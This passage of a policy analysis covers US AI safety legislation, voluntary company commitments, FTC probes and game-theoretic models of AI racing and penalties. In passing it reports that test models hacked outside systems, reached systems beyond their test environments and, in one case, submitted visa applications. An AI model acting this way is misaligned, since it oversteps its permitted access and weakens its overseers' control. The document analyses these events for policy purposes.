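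This makes preemption the hardest part of any deal. For many Republicans and the White House, a single national rule is a main reason to legislate. Many Democrats and most of the safety groups see state laws as the only protection enacted so far. The split doesn't follow party lines exactly, as the 99 to 1 vote and Maloy's position show. A compromise like the FRONTIER Act, with narrow preemption in return for real federal duties, looks like the most plausible route. Even Americans for Responsible Innovation, in its conditions for a federal framework, would accept narrow preemption if the federal rules were strong enough.

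Committees may also compete over who oversees the law, because legislators tend to favour agencies that answer to their own committee. The FRONTIER Act puts the regulator in the Commerce Department, while Hawley and Blumenthal chose the Energy Department. The House sent the FRONTIER Act to its science committee as well as to Energy and Commerce, so two chairs can delay it. These disputes seldom kill a bill that the leadership wants, but they can delay it for months.

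People close to Congress have predicted the timing poorly. The bill expected in mid-September never appeared. Kennedy was more accurate when he told Everett and Gold (2026) in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that passing an AI bill would be impossible before the elections and probably in the lame-duck session too. After the elections, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) wrote in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that the result could bring a federal standard but wouldn't end the patchwork of state laws. None of these predictions came with a probability.

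A bill can be likely to clear each step in Congress and at the White House but still be unlikely to become law. If a bill had a 70 percent chance of getting through the committees, then a 60 percent chance of passing both chambers, then an 80 percent chance of being signed, its chance of clearing all three steps would be about 34 percent. These numbers are invented, and the steps are related, because a bill that enough Republican senators support is also one the president is more likely to sign. Another serious incident could change the odds in weeks. Still, a federal safety statute by the end of 2027 seems less likely than not.

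Even if Congress passed a bill, its duties might not apply immediately. The FRONTIER Act gives large developers a year after enactment to publish their frameworks and arrange their first audits. If the president signed it on 1 July 2027, the minimum requirements would be due that December and the duties would start in July 2028. If a company began spending in December 2026 only because it expected this law, it would be about nineteen months early and would have to guess the minimum requirements.

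## Voluntary commitments and how far companies have kept them

Congress may well not pass an AI safety law by the end of 2027, and until it does, the federal government relies mainly on the companies' public promises. The early-payment argument assumes that a law would influence companies more than those promises do. A law that repeated the promises would add little to anyone's spending if companies already kept them. But if many companies don't, a careful company is already paying for safety measures that its rivals have promised and not carried out.

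### Why a company might keep its word

A company that breaks a public promise can lose customers, employees and investors. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that Sam Altman had said OpenAI would put off selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". Such a delay is costly, although OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time. But the threat of these losses only deters a company from breaking a promise if outsiders would find out. The same article mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Customers couldn't react during those months because they didn't know about the warnings.

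A contract can make a developer's promise legally binding. A bank that buys access to a model can require the developer to test each new version for security flaws, and can sue if the developer doesn't. But customers mostly bargain for their own protection. A bank has little reason to pay extra for a clause about biological weapons, so contracts probably do more for reliability and privacy than for risks to people outside the contract.

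A promise is also easier to keep when rivals have made the same one, because each company then gives up less by keeping it. If one company gains by breaking the promise, the others have less reason to keep it.

Companies may also keep their promises in order to persuade lawmakers that a law is unnecessary. They have this incentive only while a law seems likely. If the promises convince Congress not to pass one, the companies have less to fear from breaking them later.

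### When a broken promise counts as deception

US consumer protection law can penalise a company for a false promise even if no law required the company to make it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. Broadly, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions. If a developer falsely advertised that outside experts test every model before release, the FTC could treat the advertisement as deceptive.

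The FTC has been investigating Anthropic and OpenAI since the summer of 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The inquiry became public on 30 September, one day after both companies signed the White House Accord (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*).

On 14 October the FTC sent each company a civil subpoena more than 50 pages long. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reported that the agency wanted documents about security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC wants to compare what the companies told customers with what they did, though it hasn't explained its theory publicly.

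Twelve days later the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that people at other AI companies received similar demands. Anthropic has warned that the inquiry could bring significant costs and force changes to the design of its models. The FTC doesn't appear to have accused either company of breaking the law.

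Anthropic also warned investors that it would probably keep facing disproportionate government scrutiny. Whether or not Anthropic is right, an agency can choose whose promises to examine. If companies think it chooses on political grounds, they have a reason to stay on good terms with the administration, but not necessarily to keep their promises.

Even if the FTC proves deception, it usually can't fine a company for a first offence. It normally obtains an order against the conduct and can seek fines if the company then violates the order. Facebook, for example, accepted an FTC order over its privacy promises in 2012 and agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion for violating it. States have similar consumer laws and can enforce them separately. On the day the FTC sent its subpoenas, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading users, including children, about the safety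 of its chatbot.

Consumer law is poorly suited to enforcing some safety promises. A promise to do more alignment research may not influence anyone's decision to buy a chatbot subscription, so a court might not consider it important enough for breaking it to count as deception. A company can also change its mind, and the FTC would generally have to show that it never meant to keep the promise or that it still claimed to be keeping it after it had stopped. The easiest way for a company to avoid liability is to make fewer or vaguer promises.

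### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 the Biden White House obtained eight commitments from seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, set out what the sixteen companies promised:

- testing their models for dangerous capabilities, with their own staff and with outsiders
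- sharing information about risks with governments and other companies
- protecting unreleased model weights from theft
- rewarding people who find and report vulnerabilities
- helping users recognise AI-generated sound and images
- publishing their models' capabilities, limitations and safety evaluations
- researching risks to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy
- using AI on major problems such as climate change and cancer detection

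The companies said they intended to follow these commitments until regulations covering the same issues came into force. So the White House was already treating the promises as a temporary measure before law, as in the early-payment argument. But the text did not specify which regulations would count. California's SB 53 requires companies to publish information about testing and to describe how they protect their model weights. A company could argue that this law has replaced its promises on those subjects. A critic could reply that requiring a company to describe its security does not replace its promise to provide it.

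The original commitments were also narrow, covering only models "more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples. On a strict reading, a company had promised nothing about a new model slightly weaker than the best one on the market. When the second group signed in September 2023, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the company's own best. New models from companies behind the frontier could then be covered, but a company could still release a cheaper model just below its best one without having promised to test it.

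At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which were stronger on paper. A few more companies joined later. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to define the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it couldn't keep the model's risk below that level. None of the three state laws contains such a ban. But each company set its own level, so one that set it very high could keep the promise without ever holding a model back.

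Companies kept the Seoul promise unevenly. The best-known American developers had published frameworks by the February 2025 deadline, but xAI's was only a draft. xAI said it would finish the document within three months, missed that date, and published a final version in August 2025.

Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025, calling it experimental, and published a safety report about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking the Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was honouring them. The commitments didn't settle whether an "experimental" model that anyone can use counts as released, so both sides had an argument. OpenAI's pledge of a fifth of its computing power was open to similar disputes.

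### How the companies scored

Wang and colleagues made the most systematic attempt to check whether companies kept the 2023 commitments. They split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each worded as an excerpt from the original text. For instance, they split the commitment on securing model weights into three indicators: whether the company has cybersecurity practices for its weights, whether it runs a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it limits access to the staff who need it.

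The researchers gave each of the 16 companies a score on each indicator, 480 scores in all, based on documents that the company itself had published by the end of 2024. They began with policies, technical reports and blog posts, then used an AI search tool to find more and checked the results themselves. A company scored 1 if its documents showed that it had done what the indicator described, and 0 otherwise.

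The average company scored 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple scored lowest, at 13 percent. The six highest scores, all at least 60 percent, belonged to the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Companies that signed earlier also tended to score higher.

Companies scored by far the lowest on weight security, averaging 17 percent. Across three indicators and 16 companies, that is roughly 8 of 48 possible points. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned all the points awarded, and the other eleven companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero.

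Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a score of zero doesn't prove a company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, was a promise to publish information. A company may protect its weights well and say nothing, since details of its defences could help a thief. Several signatories also mostly don't develop models, so protecting unreleased weights wasn't a large part of their business. The 17 percent figure is therefore better evidence that outsiders can't check whether companies protect their weights than that companies have poor security.

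The same limit can make a company look better than it is. The researchers didn't use press reports, leaks or outside tests, so a company could score well by describing its practices generously. The study also can't show whether the commitments changed anything. A company that would have tested its models anyway gets the same score as one that started testing because it had promised to. This matters for the early-payment argument, because a company doesn't add to its safety spending by promising what it already does.

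The researchers recommend that future commitments be precise, fit each company's business, and be publicly verifiable, for example through a report from each company six months after signing. SB 53 now requires some of this.

The leading companies did less well on a broader scorecard, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*. For the December 2025 edition, a panel of experts graded eight developers using public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest grade, a C+, and Google DeepMind got a C. The other five, Meta, xAI and three Chinese companies, all got some form of D. No company got higher than a D for its plans to keep control of AI systems far more capable than today's.

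Wang and colleagues scored companies against what they had promised, while the institute's panel scored them against what its members thought adequate. The institute campaigns for much stricter limits on AI, and a more lenient panel would probably have given better grades. The ranking is harder to dismiss, because Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in the leading group in both exercises. Companies that had made the same promise therefore still differed in safety.

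### The White House Accord

By September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed that models under test had reached systems outside their test environments. On 29 September the Trump administration obtained its own set of promises, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the president's preferred name for AI. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should have what the Accord calls four layers of controls and audits, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as follows:

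- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and make sure it doesn't hack into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and gets problems fixed
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the teams and auditors and sees that the company acts on them

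The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. The Accord mentions that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the Accord. According to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, the heads of Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the lunch where the others agreed to it. Both companies had signed the 2023 commitments. No Chinese developer is a party to the Accord.

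Mark Zuckerberg of Meta came up with the idea and circulated the draft, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia helped win support for it. This may be why six competitors agreed on a text so quickly, but a company drafting rules for itself is unlikely to include much that it would find hard. For example, none of the four layers specifically covers protecting model weights from theft, and Meta was among the companies that scored zero on that commitment in the study by Wang and colleagues.

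The Accord originally had no timetable. On 3 December the signatories met the administration's AI task force and agreed on some dates, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, attended in xAI's place. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will introduce the technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have "minimum internal standards" for those controls. The White House said only that the companies "will aim" to have the board committees meet by the same January date.

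These deadlines are mostly for setting things up. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could sign a contract with an auditor on 31 December and receive the first report a year later. Each company also appears to set its own standards. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes wording that asks the auditor to assess whether the controls "are operating as intended". A company whose controls were intended to do very little could therefore pass, as it could under the Illinois law.

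The best argument for the Accord is speed. If the signatories meet their deadline, they will all have outside auditors about three months after signing. Illinois's audit duty, the first in any state, starts a year later, and the FRONTIER Act's would start later still. Biden's executive order, by comparison, lasted nearly fifteen months without producing a final reporting rule. The Accord also deals directly with models that break into other systems, a risk that SB 53 largely failed to cover.

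A second advantage is flexibility, because companies don't have to wait for a legislature before replacing a control that no longer works. Wang and colleagues, who are critical of voluntary measures overall, accept that such measures let companies try different methods and pursue goals other than reducing their legal risk. If the auditors try several ways of checking a model's alignment in 2027, lawmakers will know more about which to require.

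The Accord has no penalties for a signatory that fails to hire an auditor by 31 December, and Microsoft and Amazon haven't promised to hire one. The Accord may also make a law less likely, because a senator who wanted to vote against a mandate could cite it as a reason. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility", although Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start" and Zuckerberg said much the same.

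The administration has tried to make up for the lack of penalties with warnings. After an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications, the task force's leaders responded in October by warning all AI companies that they would not tolerate late reports, poor fixes or a failure to accept responsibility, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The task force is building a system for companies to report incidents, but it did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first official meeting.

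The warning has some substance because Andrew Ferguson, one of the task force's leaders, also chairs the FTC. If a company falsely announced in January that an independent auditor was checking its models, the FTC could investigate the announcement as deception. That would give the Accord some legal force, but only over what the companies say about it. A company that openly withdrew would probably be safe from such an investigation.

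According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, six countries and ten companies signed France's Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November 2026, promising outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The call has no deadlines and no common limit on risk, and it doesn't specify who decides when testing is appropriate. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed it. Google and Meta, which had signed the Accord six weeks earlier, did not. Companies can choose which promises to make, so even two texts about much the same problem didn't cover the same rivals.

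### Safeguards that depend on rivals

The commitments companies write for themselves are usually far more detailed than the ones they sign with governments, but they are also easier to revise. The three leading American developers have all made theirs depend partly on what their rivals do.

OpenAI added such a clause in April 2025, when it updated its Preparedness Framework. If another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements", the company wrote. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The same update removed persuasion from the risk categories the framework tracks. OpenAI said it would handle that risk in other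 ways, including through its rules for users.

In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its own protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". It reasoned that the measures would protect society only if all relevant developers provided similar protection. Unlike OpenAI, it set no conditions for using the clause.

Anthropic's policy has changed the most. The first version, from 2023, allowed looser restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it risked catastrophe. By October 2024 the exception also covered an ordinary competitor reaching a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection. In that case, Anthropic wrote, "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because it would then be adding little to the danger. In May 2025, shortly before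 releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic also narrowed the range of insiders its security had to protect against.

The February 2026 rewrite went further and dropped the general commitment to pause, the part of the old policy that could have hurt the company most. The new version separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and tied a possible delay to whether the company had a significant lead over its rivals. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that commitments by one company made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Not every change weakened the policy, since Anthropic also promised more regular public reports on the risks of its models.

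Meta's first framework, from February 2025, made a similar allowance without mentioning competitors. It reserved its highest risk category for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. A Meta model might therefore fall outside that category if a rival had already released one that could give an attacker the same help.

A decent argument for these clauses is that keeping a model off the market prevents less harm if anyone can already use a rival's model to design a weapon, while the company still loses the sales. Writing down the exception is also more honest than promising to hold firm and then not doing so.

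However, a second dangerous model can still increase the risk. It may be cheaper, easier to steal, or better at some of the steps an attacker needs. The company that wants to release it also decides whether a rival's safeguards are comparable, usually with little information about what the rival does internally.

The clauses could also lower standards in stages. Suppose the safeguards of three companies block 95, 80 and 60 percent of attempts to get help with a weapon. Under a rule like OpenAI's, the most careful company could drop from 95 to 61 percent and still be more protective than the weakest one, provided it judged that the overall risk hadn't meaningfully risen. The middle company could do the same. No company appears to have publicly invoked such a clause to lower its safeguards for a particular model.

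State law does little to stop a company from lowering its safeguards under an exception in its published framework, because the company is still following that framework.

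## How a legal duty changes a company's incentives

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have made some of their safeguards depend on what rivals do. A hypothetical example shows why a company would do this and how large a penalty would have to be to deter it.

### Two companies and one prize

Suppose two AI companies race for a prize of 100, such as the profits from leading the market. Each decides once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to be careful or fast. Being careful costs a company 5. If both make the same choice, each has a 50 percent chance of winning, but a fast company beats a careful one 80 percent of the time. Each fast company also creates a risk of accidents that costs both companies an expected 12.

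Two careful companies therefore get 50 − 5 = 45 each, and two fast ones get 50 − 24 = 26 each. If only one is fast, it gets 80 − 12 = 68, and the careful one gets 20 − 5 − 12 = 3.

| What a company gets | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| If it is careful | 45 | 3 |
| If it is fast | 68 | 26 |

A company gains 23 by going fast, whatever its rival does. Its chance of winning rises by 30 percentage points, which is worth 30, and it saves the 5 it would have spent on being careful, but its own expected losses rise by 12. So both companies go fast and get 26 each, although each would have got 45 if both had been careful. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The example leaves out harm to anyone but the two companies, so it understates how bad the race is for society.

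If both companies promise to be careful, the numbers in the table stay the same. A company that trusts its rival gets 68 by breaking its own promise and 45 by keeping it, while one that distrusts its rival gets 26 or 3. Breaking the promise gains the company 23 in either case, so it has reason to keep the promise only if it would lose more than that by breaking it, for example in customers or staff. If outsiders would notice a breach only one time in four, the loss when they did notice would have to exceed 92, which is almost the whole prize.

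If a law puts an expected penalty of 24 on going fast, a fast company gets 44 against a careful rival and 2 against a fast one, in each case one less than it would get by being careful. Both companies are therefore careful, neither pays the penalty, and each ends up 19 better off than if both went fast without the law. A company that only wants profit could sensibly lobby for such a law, provided it also binds the rival. But an expected penalty of 20 would be worse for the companies than no law, because both would still go fast and each would be left with 6.

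Companies are more likely to keep a promise to be careful if they expect to race again. Suppose each stays careful as long as the other does, and goes fast in every later race once the other has cheated. Cheating then gains 23 now and loses 19 in each race that follows, so the promise holds if the chance of another race is at least about 55 percent. Each company must also be able to see what the other did. Companies that think one race will settle who leads the industry for good have much less reason to keep the promise.

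### How much a fine deters

The expected penalty for breaking a law is the fine multiplied by the chance that the authority discovers the breach and punishes it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds the loss of reputation to the penalty and works through an example from Indian data protection. Compliance costs a company 100 million rupees a year, the maximum fine is 2.5 billion, and the loss of reputation is another 1 billion. If the chance of a breach that the authority detects and punishes is 15 percent, breaking the law costs an expected 525 million rupees, about five times as much as complying. Complying would still cost less if the chance were 3 percent. The fine in this example is large enough to deter the company, provided the regulator has the staff to catch violations.

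Frontier developers face much smaller maximum fines under US state law than under EU law. A developer with an annual turnover of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million in the EU, which is 3 percent of turnover. In California, New York or Illinois, the maximum for a first violation is $1 million, which the company takes in about every 26 minutes. If a violation had a 10 percent chance of being detected and drew the maximum fine, the expected penalty would be $60 million in the EU and $100,000 in any of the three states.

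The company would weigh these penalties against what it gains by skipping the precaution. Its turnover is about $1.7 billion a month. If releasing a model a month early raised that month's revenue by a tenth, the gain would be $167 million. The expected EU fine would exceed this if the chance of detection were above 28 percent, but the $1 million fine would not, even if detection were certain. Revenue overstates the gain because serving customers costs money, but a lead over competitors can also keep raising revenue after the month is over.

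A month is worth much more in Gan's model of three competing companies. Ignoring the extra danger, arriving a month earlier is worth about 2.75 percent of what the company expects its business to be worth at the end of the race. Nearly all of this gain comes from better odds of winning the commercial prize. For a business worth $200 billion, a month would be worth $5.5 billion, about nine times the EU's maximum fine for the company above. Gan set the strength of competition so that the companies in the model would race at an assumed speed, so the figure is the value of a month implied by hard racing, not a measurement of any real company's gain.

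Companies also obey the law for reasons other than fines. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025) notes that some firms break rules because they don't understand them, and that guidance may work better than threats for those firms. A frontier developer with a large legal department probably isn't one of them. It could still lose customers and staff if it were found to have broken the law, but at a 10 percent chance of detection, that loss would have to be nearly $1.7 billion, or a month's turnover, to offset a $167 million gain.

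### Blocking a release

When a regulator can keep a model off the market, as the European Commission can, the penalty grows with the model's value. In the two-company example, suppose there is no fine, but the regulator sometimes catches a fast company and blocks its release, so the rival wins the prize. Suppose also that a block leaves the accident risk in place, because that risk comes from development. A 29 percent chance of being blocked is then enough to make both companies careful.

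If the prize doubles to 200, a fine has to rise from 23 to 53 to have the same effect. The chance of a block only has to rise to about 33 percent, because a blocked company now loses a prize twice as large. This difference matters for AI because the prize may grow much faster than legislators update their fines.

The threat of being blocked is weaker if companies doubt that the regulator will carry it out. Blocking a company also hurts its customers, and a government may hesitate to hold back a company it sees as a national champion. Mistakes by the regulator weaken the incentive too. If it blocked careful and fast companies equally often, the threat would give them no reason to be careful.

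Compulsory testing before release, which Dario Amodei has proposed, would make a breach harder to hide because the company would have to bring the model to the testers, and the authority would not have to discover the release on its own. But testing helps only with dangers the tests can find, and a company could still use an unreleased model internally unless the law covered that too.

### Whether rivals would slow down without a law

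In the example, moving fast is the better choice for each company whatever its rival does. That need not be true if a disaster would ruin both companies and each can respond to the other. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that maximise profit, see each other's progress, and can change speed at any time. Society's ability to handle AI safely improves at a fixed rate, which is slower than the companies' top speed. Whenever the leading company's AI is more advanced than society can handle safely, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

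The outcome depends on how the danger of racing, *λ*, compares with two cutoffs. A company's own progress raises its profit at rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers that profit at rate *β*. The speed of safety progress, as a fraction of the companies' top speed, is *g*.

- If *λ* is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the companies can't sustain a safe pace, because each would gain by racing.
- If *λ* is between that value and (1 − *g*)*α*, either pattern can last. A company that expects its rival to race will race, but both can also keep to a safe pace.
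- If *λ* is above (1 − *g*)*α*, constant racing can't last, because a company would gain by slowing down even if its rival didn't. Keeping to a safe pace can.

For example, with *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If safety progress speeds up to *g* = 0.9, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so the companies can sustain a safe pace at much lower levels of danger.

A law could be most useful in the middle range of danger, where it might only need to convince each company that the other will slow down. Even requiring disclosure could help, because Fudenberg and Koh find that slowing down is harder to sustain when companies can hide what they have built. If progress stays secret for six months and safety advances at half the top speed, a company that secretly races can build a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival reacts. An outside evaluator who reported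 on internal models would shorten that delay. Disclosure wouldn't help if the danger were below the lower cutoff.

In the model, safety improves by itself and companies can't pay to improve it faster, so the model is about speed rather than safety investment. Its companies also care only about their own lost profits. If they cared about harm to others, they would slow down more readily.

In Gan's model, the companies race even when racing carries a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. One reason is that each company chooses a single research share for the whole period, so it can't threaten to speed up if a rival cheats. A racing company accepts another month of delay only if this lowers the total hazard by at least 0.083, while a reduction of 0.0025 would be enough for the three companies acting as one. If all three promised to go at the slower pace they would choose together, each would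 gain by speeding up again, so the promise would collapse.

If one company kept to that pace anyway, its two rivals would reduce the share of their computing power spent on capability research only from 50 to 35 percent. The probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 57 percent. That 18-point drop is 27 percent of the reduction that a rule binding all three companies would achieve.

Gan's results also suggest that lawmakers have to consider how companies will use whatever a law leaves unregulated. If a law raised safety research from 5 to 25 percent of computing power but did not limit speed, the companies in the model would raise capability research from 50 to 75 percent, leaving no computing power for customers. The probability of catastrophe would fall to about 54 percent. With the same safety share and a common limit on speed, it would be about 4 percent. Real companies would probably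 not go as far as those in the model, which earn nothing from customers during the race. But a shift toward capability research is plausible, since a company that feels safer has less reason to hold back.

### Penalising everyone or only those who promised

Some researchers worry that a law would slow development that was worth the risk. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) and *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) study this with a model of many developers that race in pairs and tend to copy whichever strategy has done best. Unsafe development is cheaper and faster than safe development, and the first to finish wins a large prize. But an unsafe developer may suffer a disaster and lose everything it gained.

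In the main example of the 2021 paper, unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast as safe development. If the chance of disaster is below a third, the extra speed is worth the risk for the developers as a group, because the two balance at exactly a third (1.5 × (1 − 1/3) = 1). If the chance is above about 78 percent, developers choose safety without intervention. Intervention is needed in the model only between those values, where safety would be better for the group but each developer still prefers speed.

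In the model, a severe and easily enforced penalty on all unsafe development makes developers act safely when the danger is moderate. It can also make them do so when the danger is low, where the lost speed is a drawback. A regulator could avoid this by penalising only the dangerous cases, but it would need to know the danger in advance, and early in a technology's life it usually doesn't.

The 2021 paper's alternative is to let each pair of developers agree to be safe, and to punish only those that agree and then cheat. A developer that refuses to sign is free to go fast, but it doesn't get an easy win, because developers willing to sign also go fast against it. In simulations, when the danger is low, most developers stay out of the agreements and take risks. When the danger is in the lower part of the middle range, most sign and punish cheats. At higher levels of danger, most are safe without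 an agreement. The results are similar whether the other developer or an outside institution does the punishing. If punishment is weak, though, some developers sign and cheat.

Developers can choose whether to sign these agreements, but they must comply once they do. Compliance with the White House Accord is voluntary even after signing, so the model gives little support for it. An accord that companies could decline to join, but that carried heavy penalties for members that broke it, would be much closer to what Han and colleagues recommend.

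The case against blanket penalties also relies on the assumption that a disaster hurts only the developer that took the risk. If a disaster harmed outsiders as much as the developer, speed would be worth the danger only when the chance of disaster was below about 17 percent, half the original cutoff. For a catastrophe that could kill many people, the range of probabilities in which a blanket penalty does harm could be very small.

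In their 2020 paper, Han and colleagues also consider rewards, where developers help a safe rival go faster, for example by sharing knowledge or staff. They find that in some conditions this encourages safety without the over-regulation that penalties can cause. A government might do something similar by reviewing models more quickly for companies with good safety records. Copying a rival's last move, which sustains cooperation in many other games, did not make the modeled race safer.

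### Rules for developers and for the businesses they supply

A law can also regulate the wrong company. Frontier developers often sell access to businesses that adapt a model for a particular use, and both can spend money to make the final product safer. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models one developer and one such business. The two companies first agree how to split the revenue, then the developer invests in safety and the business adds to it. In the model, customers pay more for a safer product, and each extra unit of safety costs more than the one before.

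Suppose they split the revenue equally and have the same costs. In the simplest version of the model, the formulas give these results:

| Rule | Final safety | Developer's profit | Business's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| The business must reach 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| The developer must reach 0.50 and the business 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Without a rule, the developer and the business each contribute 0.25 to the product's safety, for a total of 0.5. If a rule then requires the business to ensure a total of at least 0.49, the developer stops investing in safety, because it knows the business must reach that level anyway. The developer still collects half of the revenue, while the business does all the safety work for almost no profit. The product's safety falls slightly, from 0.5 to 0.49.

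Stricter rules for both the developer and the business make the product twice as safe and raise both companies' profits. A promise between them wouldn't have achieved this, because once the developer had invested more, the business would have gained by doing less than it had agreed to do. As in the two-company race, the law gives each company a reason to trust the other.

Weak rules don't backfire in Tsoy's model, where several businesses compete. A legal safety minimum for the businesses either raises the developer's safety investment or leaves it unchanged. A minimum for the developer can lead the businesses to spend less on safety, but total safety investment doesn't fall. Tsoy attributes the difference from Laufer and colleagues' results to their simplified cost function and to their not modelling competition and bargaining directly. The timing of the bargain probably matters too. Tsoy's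 developer negotiates its fee after investing in safety, so it can charge for some of the money it saves the businesses. Laufer and colleagues' developer gets the same share of revenue whoever does the safety work.

Tsoy's result has limits. Very strict rules can make businesses stop using the model or drive the developer out of the market. The analysis also assumes perfect enforcement and leaves out catastrophic risks. The frontier laws in force apply mainly to developers, so the backfiring that Laufer and colleagues describe is less likely. The risk would grow if lawmakers weakened developers' duties and regulated only the businesses that use their models.

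### An experiment with human players

These models assume that companies respond to payoffs consistently. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in such a race. They paired participants recruited online and asked each to play a company developing a technology. The analysis covers 338 people.

In each round, both players chose safe or unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved the player forward one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units of play money. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with the share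 of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. For example, a player in the 60 percent group who chose unsafe development in half the rounds had a 30 percent chance of a setback.

Before collecting the data, the researchers registered a prediction that people would be safer when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They found no significant difference. They also predicted that people's general attitude to risk would help explain their choices, but it didn't. They added the 10 percent group later.

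The findings that gave the paper its title are exploratory, meaning the researchers looked for patterns after their predictions had failed. The clearest pattern was imitation. In the fullest versions of the analysis, when the two players were level and a player's last choice had been safe, the odds of that player choosing unsafe development were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just done so. The evidence on falling behind is weaker. Players who were ahead were significantly less likely to choose unsafe development in one of the two fullest versions (*p* = 0.048) but not in the other (*p* = 0.113). Fernández Domingos and Han warn that these are associations and don't show that one player's choice caused the other's.

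A setback in the experiment works somewhat like a sanction, since it takes away the winnings of a player who cut corners. But the experiment didn't test a law or a penalty, and only the player who took the risk could suffer from it. Raising the maximum chance of a setback from 60 to 90 percent had no clear effect, which is a reason to be cautious about assuming that likelier penalties deter more. Companies may respond more than people playing an online game, because they have more at stake and employ lawyers to work out the odds. If the imitation result holds up in further experiments, a penalty that stopped one company from cutting corners might also make its rivals more careful.

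### Liability and insurance

Liability law can also make companies pay for the harm they cause. The state then doesn't need to decide in advance which precautions are best, because a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to look for the cheapest way to prevent them.

If a fast company in the two-company example had to compensate its rival for the expected loss of 12, its gain from speed would fall from 23 to 11, so both companies would still go fast. Liability would make them careful only if they also had to pay for more than 11 of expected harm to outsiders. Gan's model gives a similar result on a larger scale. If each company took into account all the danger its own research creates for the industry, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 33 percent. A common limit on speed would reduce it to 6 percent, because the companies would no longer be competing to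 arrive first.

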